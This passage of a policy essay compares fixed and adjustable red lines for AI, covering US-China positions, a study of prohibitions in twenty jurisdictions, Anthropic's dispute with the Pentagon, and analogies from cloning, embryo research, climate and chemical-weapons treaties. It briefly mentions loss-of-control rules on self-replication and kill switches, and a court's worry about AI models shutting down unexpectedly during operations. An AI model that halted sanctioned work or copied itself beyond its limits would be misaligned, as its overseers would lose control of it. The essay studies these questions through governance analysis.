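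The last drawback of fixed red lines is the distrust that follows when a company moves one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework made some people trust its remaining commitments less, including new ones that the company may well intend to keep. Since that framework was the model for many others, some of the distrust may spread to companies that have not changed theirs. If critics punish a company more for withdrawing a promise to pause than for never making one, the safest course for the next company is to promise very little.

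## Who supports red lines, who refuses them, and what precision costs

Each detail added to a red line makes it more useful but also gives someone a reason to refuse it. Nearly every government agrees that people should stay in control of AI, but only some nuclear-armed states have promised that a person will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and none has invited foreign inspectors to check the software in its command system. Vague wording allows people to sign the same statement even if they would disagree about the first real case. The Global Call for AI Red Lines partly avoided such disagreements by leaving diplomats to define the lines.

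Which supporters a detail loses matters more than how many. If each detail puts off a tenth of the remaining governments, 59 of every hundred are left after five details. That would make a respectable treaty if the other 41 had no frontier AI companies. But the companies that build the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, so a limit on what models can do needs both governments' support, or a way to put pressure on them from outside.

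### The United States and China

On 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call's launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that other members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or through national frameworks. Kratsios repeated the American position at the Delhi summit in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracies and centralised control would spoil the benefits of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still endorsed the summit's largely voluntary declaration.

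Kratsios objected to an international authority, not to any particular prohibition. The day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI system to verify compliance. Washington won't let an international body decide whether somebody has crossed a line, but it might still accept a ban on AI help with biological weapons if each country enforced the ban itself.

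The United States and China have found it easier to deal with each other directly. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or agree to inspections, so the agreement leaves open whether a commander is in control when a machine recommends a launch and there are four minutes to respond. The agreement also required little of either government, since neither wanted to give that decision to a computer.

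Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima understanding, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since even an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in each decision.

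The term "red line" is common in Chinese policy. The government has for years defended a red line of about 120 million hectares of farmland, a limit that surveyors can check. Chinese scientists signed the Beijing statement, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory sets red lines for models, but the government itself has mostly preferred the looser principle of human control over AI.

Adding detail to a red line can lose support, but it can also gain support if each detail narrows the prohibition. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention for its whole task, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five, a state could sign it and still build everything it planned, because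 hardly any army would want such a weapon.

### What twenty middle powers forbid

Governments without a frontier developer of their own have also been writing rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what those rules forbid in a sample that includes the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, using the same search terms everywhere and working from the original texts. They recorded searches that found nothing as carefully as those that found something, and outside experts helped check the results.

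They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI and sorted them by target.

| Target of the prohibition | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A use, whatever the system can do | 90 | 71% |
| A capability, whatever anyone does with it | 24 | 19% |
| A harmful outcome, whatever the design or intent | 13 | 10% |

About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Only one of the 127 prohibitions covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyberattacks. None specifies the capability level at which it takes effect. The Global Call's organisers say states can readily agree on red lines, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators would find little national practice to build on for the most severe dangers. This conclusion is unwelcome for the campaign, and one of the paper's five authors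 works at The Future Society, which helped organise the campaign.

Part of the explanation is that these governments can regulate the people who use and sell AI within their borders but have little control over the training of models abroad. They also tend to build on existing law, so prohibitions are most common in areas such as children's safety and manipulation, where a criminal code or an online safety regulator already existed.

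The figures on loss of control show how far apart governments would be at the start of a negotiation. Emirati ethics texts say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and for kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out a process that can bar a developer from proceeding. Each approach is reasonable, but a model could satisfy one and fail another.

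Governments also seem most willing to issue absolute bans where they have least to enforce, since a ban is easier to issue if nobody will have to investigate breaches. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 don't specify how a breach would be detected. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the Emirates, largely in ethics documents. In the EU, where regulators have real powers, 90% of the prohibitions are conditional.

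The count is an imperfect measure of what is legal. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, where a government would put most rules on weapons. They also left out general laws that never mention AI, under which using a chatbot to make nerve gas would still be a crime in Kenya or Japan. And they treated each section of a text as one record, which gives more weight to governments that write long laws. Correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse the ratio of nearly four to one between uses and capabilities, but the count, with its single prohibition on weapons, understates how far the law as a whole restricts them.

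### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-documented example of the possible drawbacks of a precise limit is a dispute over two restrictions on the use of AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat that as a security problem, and in July 2025 they awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous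 warfare.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended each limit differently. He argued that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable to run them, and that Anthropic had offered to work on improving its reliability. The limit on weapons depended on how reliable AI was, so only the limit on surveillance was a red line in the strict sense of forbidding something whatever its benefits.

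Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If that was true, the two sides agreed about the conduct but disagreed about whether a supplier may limit it by contract. Kratsios had taken much the same position at the UN. A government may refuse a limit it never plans to cross because accepting it would concede that someone else has the right to set one.

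Anthropic's attempt to be flexible may have made this worse, because it made the limit easier to attack. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, told the court that in December 2025 the company had offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time to ask for one. Michael cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over the military. A limit without exceptions would have given Anthropic no part in any operation.

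On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under laws meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems.

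The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the agencies that moved to drop Claude within days. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars and says the designation damaged its reputation ahead of a planned share sale, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, with safeguards that Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Because the Pentagon had another supplier, Anthropic's refusal may have cost the company a great deal without changing what the military can do.

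Anthropic gained many allies, including Microsoft, nearly two dozen former military leaders, almost 50 Google and OpenAI employees, civil liberties groups, a union of government workers and a group of Catholic theologians, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

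Most of the organisations that filed briefs defended Anthropic's right to refuse and said less about whether its limits were good. The former officers wrote about the misuse of security powers, the civil liberties groups about free speech, and Microsoft about the risk to other contractors. The Google and OpenAI employees and the theologians did endorse the limits. The filers formed the kind of coalition Sunstein describes, in which people reach one conclusion for different reasons, but their shared conclusion was that the punishment was wrong.

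The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch off a model once it was deployed. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

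On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, parts of the government have kept working with the company. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its Mythos model, which suggests that a developer can survive a costly refusal if its product is good enough.

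The two limits were terms of use and did not come from Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic risk, which concern what its models can do. In the same week that the company defied Hegseth, it dropped its commitment to pause, partly because its rivals would carry on. The same argument applied to the Pentagon contract, since OpenAI was ready to take the work, but Anthropic kept both limits.

The comparison is a little unfair to the company. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep most of the others, but it might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused development for long. The limits on use were also easier to explain, because anyone can picture a government reading everybody's messages. The people who might object to that were already organised, while a threshold for automated AI research had no comparable group of defenders outside the field.

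The case also shows that a limit can harm the company that sets it even when the limit can't be enforced. Anthropic had no test for either prohibition and no way to detect a breach, but it still suffered because a powerful customer objected to the stated prohibitions. Leaving out inspections may therefore fail to win an opponent's support if the opponent mainly objects to having the limit at all.

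### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under the statement, the prohibition would stay in place until there is strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.

More than 800 people had signed by the day of the launch. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

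This design resists dilution better than the Global Call's. The introduction mentions many worries, from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction, but the signatories ask only for a prohibition, so no other demand can crowd out catastrophic risk. Somebody who cares about jobs can support the prohibition without adding a demand about jobs.

The statement's drawback is that nobody can tell when a developer is about to break it. A company could correctly say that each new model falls short of superintelligence until it builds one that doesn't. The conditions are also loose, since the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who later supported Anthropic in court, dismissed the statement as pleasant to sign and impossible to turn into policy. That seems too harsh for a public appeal, which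 can succeed by making an idea respectable. A law, though, would have to spell out nearly all the details that the signatories might argue about.

Polls suggest the same trade-off between detail and support. The institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025, in which 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until someone has proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. About 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The 64% combines two different views, and the first is hard to reject, since few people would tell an interviewer they favour building something dangerous before anyone has checked it.

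An earlier British poll asked separately about a safety requirement and a ban. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. According to *Time* magazine, 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and a smaller majority, 60%, would support outlawing AI smarter than humans.

Campaigners for strict limits paid for both surveys, and neither measured what respondents would give up for a ban, such as cheaper medicine or a lead over China. The Social Change Lab's trial in Britain found that extinction moved people to act far less than job losses did. Public support for a prohibition looks broad but not very deep, and legislators facing a determined industry will probably notice that.

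### The case for other tools

Some critics think the wrong people are drawing the lines. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military can't depend on a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not the head of an AI company. But it supports putting limits in law rather than in contracts, and the administration has resisted many of those laws too. It is also weaker when the law was written before the uses it now permits were possible, as Amodei said of bought data.

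Rights groups have nearly the opposite complaint. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other organisations filed a brief supporting neither side in Anthropic's case, arguing that the military's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether a target was lawful. In their view, a line at "fully autonomous" weapons is in the wrong place and makes everything short of it look acceptable, an objection that could be raised against any precise limit.

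The same groups have reason to worry about lists that cover only catastrophes. Schwab and colleagues checked their 127 prohibitions against the six areas that came up in all of the Global Call's workshops, and only 43% fitted. The rest included eight from the EU's AI Act, among them bans on scraping facial images and on using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. A list limited to the six areas would therefore omit some of the firmest AI prohibitions in force anywhere. They would remain law, but the people who fought for them would have little reason to work for the list.

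Advocates of pacing accept that AI could be catastrophic but doubt that fixed prohibitions are the best response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law under which frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training runs. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

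The waiting period avoids a weakness of the Beijing line on self-improvement. An inspector only has to check whether enough days have passed, not judge whether a manager's cursory approval counts as human assistance. Nor does anyone have to predict which capability will be dangerous. But the rule guarantees only a delay. If the evaluators find something alarming on day 80 and can't agree on what it means, the rule by itself still allows the developer to go ahead on day 90.

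Everything then depends on the power to block training, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense: adaptable, but easy to weaken without anyone noticing.

More detail brought opposition here as well. In September, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's general call for a slowdown. Axios reported that the Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is natural, since large developers can afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones. But a law that applied only to the most expensive training runs would spare most small companies.

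Amodei still supports some red lines. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. He seems to want fixed prohibitions on what governments do with AI and case-by-case judgement of what models can do, which is roughly the division the middle powers have reached.

His own company's experience suggests a reason to write down more of the second kind. A government would hold the power to block a training run, and in February 2026 the American government tried to cut Anthropic off from its agencies and contractors over two contract clauses. An official with broad discretion could call a run risky because the developer had been difficult. A published threshold would limit the official as well as the company, so a developer that expects to quarrel with its government may want more precision in the law.

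## How earlier fixed limits held, broadened or were revised

Scientists and companies only began drawing red lines for AI in 2023, so there is little evidence of how those lines hold up over time. Limits on human cloning, embryo research, global warming and chemical weapons are older, and all four have faced competing demands or new technology.

### A cloning ban that every government wanted

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. The proposed ban looked like an ideal red line because the act was specific, nobody had yet done it, and no government wanted to defend it.

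But medical researchers use the same technique to make cloned embryos, from which they take cells without any plan to create a baby. Costa Rica, the United States and more than 40 other countries wanted to ban this "therapeutic" cloning as well, because it destroys the embryos. Belgium, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and ten others wanted a treaty that banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide on therapeutic cloning for itself.

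The table follows the dispute through the record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | The Assembly's legal committee puts the subject off for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 9 December 2003 | The Assembly shortens the delay to one year | No vote | | |
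| 19 November 2004 | The legal committee gives up on a treaty and turns to a declaration | No vote | | |
| 18 February 2005 | The legal committee approves the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | The Assembly adopts the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

In 2003, all 14 sponsors of the narrower proposal voted for the two-year delay. They apparently preferred to go without a treaty for the time being rather than risk one that banned their research.

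The UN Declaration on Human Cloning calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Three years of talks had turned a precise prohibition into general language. The delegates from South Korea and Syria said each state should decide for itself what "human life" meant, while the British delegate feared that others would read the text as a total ban. The declaration also covers genetic engineering, the exploitation of women, and the need for research funders to consider HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Reproductive cloning, the original subject, is named only in the preamble, where Belgium won a vote of 59 to 47 to include it.

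The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises speeches in which many delegates said the talks had departed from their original purpose. Singapore's representative said that the shared concern about reproductive cloning "was hijacked by those wanting to ban cloning for beneficial medical purposes". Canada and Norway already prohibited all human cloning at home, yet both voted against the declaration. Canada objected to the wider mandate, and Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text. Belgium, China and Sweden said they did not consider themselves bound by the declaration, and Britain and Japan said they would continue therapeutic research.

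In its FAQ, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the declaration among its historical precedents and credits it with "a crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning. That claim doesn't hold up well. Governments already opposed reproductive cloning before the talks began, and UNESCO had declared in 1997 that it should not be permitted. The talks were supposed to turn that agreement into binding law, but they failed. The declaration received 84 votes in favour, from 44% of the UN's 191 members. Seven more delegations later said they had meant to vote yes, which would have raised the share to 48%. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being since, but national laws, the medical dangers and a lack of demand explain that at least as well as the declaration does.

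Supporters of a total ban saw the result differently. C-FAM's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* called it a "historic pro-life victory". They would have counted a treaty against reproductive cloning alone as a defeat, because governments could have taken it as permission to clone embryos for research. But Bernard Siegel, who had lobbied for the narrower ban, doubted that they had won much. BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* quotes him as saying the declaration was meant to "mask" the failure to outlaw therapeutic cloning.

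A rule about which topics could be added to the list would not have saved the treaty, because the added demand was also about cloning. A proposed treaty against AI systems that copy themselves could fail in the same way if people who want to prohibit superintelligence refused to sign a treaty that seemed to allow everything it didn't ban.

### Fourteen days

Embryo research has a much simpler limit, which bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American government advisory board proposed it in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed it in 1984. In 1990 Britain made it a crime to keep an embryo longer, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* finds some version of the limit in almost every country whose regulations permit embryo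 research.

The committee chose a point around two weeks because that is about when the primitive streak appears, a line of cells from which the body's layout develops. After it forms, an embryo can no longer split into twins. But embryos develop at different speeds, so a limit based on the streak itself would have led to arguments over what someone had seen through a microscope. Warnock admitted the exact number was arbitrary. As BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) recounts, she defended it on the grounds that "everyone can count up to 14" and that anyone can keep and check records.

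The 14-day rule benefited from being countable, but for decades it barely constrained researchers. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* points out that when the American board proposed it, laboratories struggled to keep embryos alive at all, and 14 days seemed like more than enough. Following the rule when they could not have broken it did not show much restraint on the scientists' part.

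The first real test of the 14-day limit came in 2016, when two teams grew human embryos for almost that long. Both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that the British team was following the law and the American team an international norm. The American team's decision is better evidence that a clear line can hold when people reach it, since no criminal penalty forced them to stop. *The beginning of becoming a human* reports that later experimenters also stopped at a stated point and destroyed the embryos, and that since 2016 at least one article a year has proposed moving the limit.

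In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists follow in many countries, withdrew its endorsement of the rule. It suggested that specialist committees could review longer experiments case by case, where the law allows them and the public broadly supports them, rather than setting a later day as the limit. In Kaplow's terms, it replaced a rule with a standard. People noticed the change, as defenders of bright lines would predict. Even the Japanese news media covered it, according to the *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* with Japan's rules.

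British law has not changed, because only Parliament can amend it. The national fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, and a review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions. Both bodies favour extending the limit while keeping it at a fixed number of days.

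There are good scientific reasons to want a later limit on embryo research. Scientists have hardly been able to study how embryos develop in the third and fourth weeks, and the research could help explain miscarriages and genetic conditions. But nobody could have made use of a longer limit before 2016, so the pressure to revise the rule grew just as it began to restrict research. AI developers were in much the same position when their models approached their thresholds. Unlike a British laboratory, which is bound by criminal law, Anthropic could revise its own policy.

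The society's 2021 guidelines added regulations on genome editing, organoids (small lab-grown versions of organs) and embryo models, which researchers build from stem cells. None of these additions displaced the 14-day limit on embryos, which is easy to check. Embryo models may come to resemble embryos closely, but the limit can't be applied to them because they never go through fertilisation, so there is no first day to count from.

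### From "dangerous interference" to a number

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments aimed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". They did not say how much interference was dangerous, so a government could call nearly any amount of warming safe without contradicting the text.

European Union ministers said in 1996 that global warming should not exceed 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. World leaders recognised the figure in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and governments formally adopted it in Cancún a year later. Small island states thought the limit was too high, because rising seas could make their countries uninhabitable even if warming stayed below 2°C, and they secured a review of the goal. Governments tightened the limit in the Paris Agreement of 2015, before warming had reached 2°C, by promising to hold it "well below" that level and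 to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

Neither number marks a known point where disaster begins. Much of the damage from warming increases gradually, and scientists can give only wide ranges for the temperatures at which ice sheets or forests might pass a point of no return. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that people cooperate well when they know exactly where disaster begins, but governments agreed on 2°C without knowing that.

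In a 2014 article in *Nature*, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel urged governments to "ditch" the 2°C goal. They thought it was effectively unachievable and let politicians pretend to be acting. They also considered average surface temperature a poor measure of the stress on the climate, because it had risen slowly for some years while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They proposed tracking several "vital signs" instead, including ocean heat and the concentration of carbon dioxide. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that surface temperature is more closely tied to the harm people suffer. In Paris a year later, governments kept the 2°C goal and added a stricter one of 1.5°C.

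A single figure was useful because scientists could work backwards from it. Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, is

warming ≈ 0.45°C × E,

where E is total emissions in trillions of tonnes. Each further tenth of a degree therefore allows about 220 billion tonnes, or five and a half years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year. Sums like this are why many governments now have a date for reaching net zero. Nobody could have calculated a date from "dangerous interference".

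The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. This did not count as breaching the Paris goal, which scientists usually read as an average over about 20 years. That reading sensibly prevents one hot year from deciding the matter, but it also delays confirmation, because a 20-year average centred on the year of crossing isn't complete until ten years later. If the world warms by about 0.25°C a decade, long-term warming will have reached roughly 1.75°C by the time anybody can confirm that it passed 1.5°C.

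Governments have kept the 1.5°C goal, but officials now speak of "overshoot", in which the temperature passes 1.5°C and comes back down later as people remove carbon dioxide from the air. António Guterres said in October 2025 that overshoot was inevitable. Three months earlier, however, the International Court of Justice had given the goal some legal weight by calling it the agreed primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement in an advisory opinion.

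The 1.5°C limit has also remained prominent on a very crowded agenda. Climate negotiators deal with finance, adaptation, forests, compensation for damage and the future of coal miners, but journalists still judge each summit by the 1.5°C limit. It has been much less effective at producing the emission cuts it implies. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that countries' pledges would still lead to 2.3°C to 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

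The main reason is that no single country can cross a temperature limit. Each country writes its own pledge, and when the pledges together fall short, no one country can be held responsible. An international limit on the total risk from AI would have the same weakness, whereas a ban on releasing a certain kind of system would apply to whoever released one.

### A ban on a purpose, with lists that change

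The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a prohibition that is very hard to alter with lists that states can update fairly easily.

The prohibition on chemical weapons depends on what people intend to do with a chemical. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. No treaty could ban chlorine outright, because cities use it to clean their water, but under this criterion a barrel of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an army intends to gas people with it.

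Inspectors can't investigate the purpose of every chemical, so the treaty also lists certain chemicals in three schedules. States must declare their work with these chemicals and accept inspections. A poison not on the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors don't routinely look for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes the prohibition much harder to change than the lists. To amend the treaty itself, a majority of all members must vote in favour, nobody may vote against, and every state that voted yes must then ratify the change. A new entry on a schedule goes through a shorter procedure:

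1. A member state sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, recommends accepting or rejecting it.
3. If no state objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands. A single objection sends the proposal to the annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
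4. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and nobody has to ratify it.

Members first used this procedure to add chemicals after somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was already illegal as a weapon but was not on any of the schedules. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia proposed five. CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that the Council accepted the western proposal and rejected the Russian one. Russia objected to the acceptance and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia then revised the disputed part of its proposal.

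OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. Chemistry World notes that they were the first additions since the treaty took effect. States that disagreed bitterly about who had carried out the attack still agreed on which chemicals to list, probably because they did not have to renegotiate the ban itself.

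An adjustable list keeps a ban up to date, but it does not make governments comply. The text of the prohibition has held much better than compliance with it in Syria. OPCW investigators reported that chlorine had been used as a weapon in Douma in April 2018. Member states disagreed over whether to believe them, and over whether the organisation should name those responsible for such attacks. They settled the question of naming by a vote, which was unusual for a body that prefers consensus.

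### What the chemical weapons inspectors say about AI

In March 2026 a working group of 15 experts advising the OPCW published its findings on AI. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that making a nerve agent used to require practical knowledge that chemists gained only through long experience. Software can now suggest how to make a molecule, and automated laboratories can run experiments for customers who never touch the equipment. The group cites a well-known study in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic.

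These tools challenge the schedules more than the ban, which covers any new poison made for use as a weapon. According to the working group, thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI could also find ways to make a known agent from ingredients that nobody has to declare. The experts want the OPCW to use the same kind of software to find such gaps first.

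The group did not propose a red line for AI models. It wrote that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI but could contribute to certification standards. It recommended keeping a list of companies that sell chemical synthesis software and identifying warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. The Global Call's FAQ suggests that such work could form the basis of red lines. It might, but a suspicious query is only a reason to investigate.

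The report also shows how easily even a specialised body can take on other business. Seven of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, including a staff chatbot and virtual-reality training for inspectors. These are reasonable goals, but they will draw on some of the same staff and money as the work on misuse.

### How the ozone treaty speeds itself up

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also has a harder and an easier procedure for making changes, but its members applied the easier one to a different part of the treaty.

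| Procedure | What it changes | How states decide | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: amendment | The ban itself | A majority of all members with no vote against, then ratification | All members |
| Chemical weapons: change to the schedules | Which chemicals states declare and open to inspection | No objection, or a decision by the conference | All members, without ratification |
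| Montreal: amendment | Which substances the treaty controls | Two-thirds of those voting, then ratification | Only states that ratify |
| Montreal: adjustment | How fast states cut substances already under control | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | All members, without ratification |

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, as it did in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators. But members can tighten existing limits through an adjustment. In 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 members adjusted the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

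Each treaty makes it easiest to change what its drafters expected to become outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention has flexible lists of chemicals because its drafters expected chemists to invent new poisons. The Montreal Protocol has a flexible timetable because its negotiators expected better science and better substitutes. The substitutes for CFCs that arrived help explain why the adjustments made the limits stricter. AI developers under pressure from rivals might use an equally easy procedure to loosen their own limits.

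### Why famous limits are a poor sample

All of these limits are famous, so they are unreliable guides to how fixed limits usually fare. The Montreal Protocol is well known because it worked, but few people remember the proposals that never got out of committee or the professional codes that people quietly stopped following.

Suppose 20 of 100 fixed limits held and 80 lapsed. If historians and campaigners still talk about 15 that held and 5 that lapsed, anyone who studied only those cases would find a 75% success rate, when the true rate was 20%. These numbers are invented, but campaigners have an obvious reason to favor precedents that held.

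Some of the limits cited as precedents did less than their reputation suggests. The Global Call cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals could cooperate during the Cold War. The rivals agreed on the text, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. The limits that worked often did so partly because of other conditions. Many armies had come to regard gas as an unreliable weapon, and manufacturers could sell replacements for CFCs.

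For a fairer test, a researcher could follow every prohibition that governments formally proposed at the UN in a given decade, including those that never reached a vote, and compare them with general warnings from the same years. The four cases can suggest how to design a limit, but finding out how often fixed limits work would require such a study.

### A fixed prohibition on self-copying, with an adjustable test

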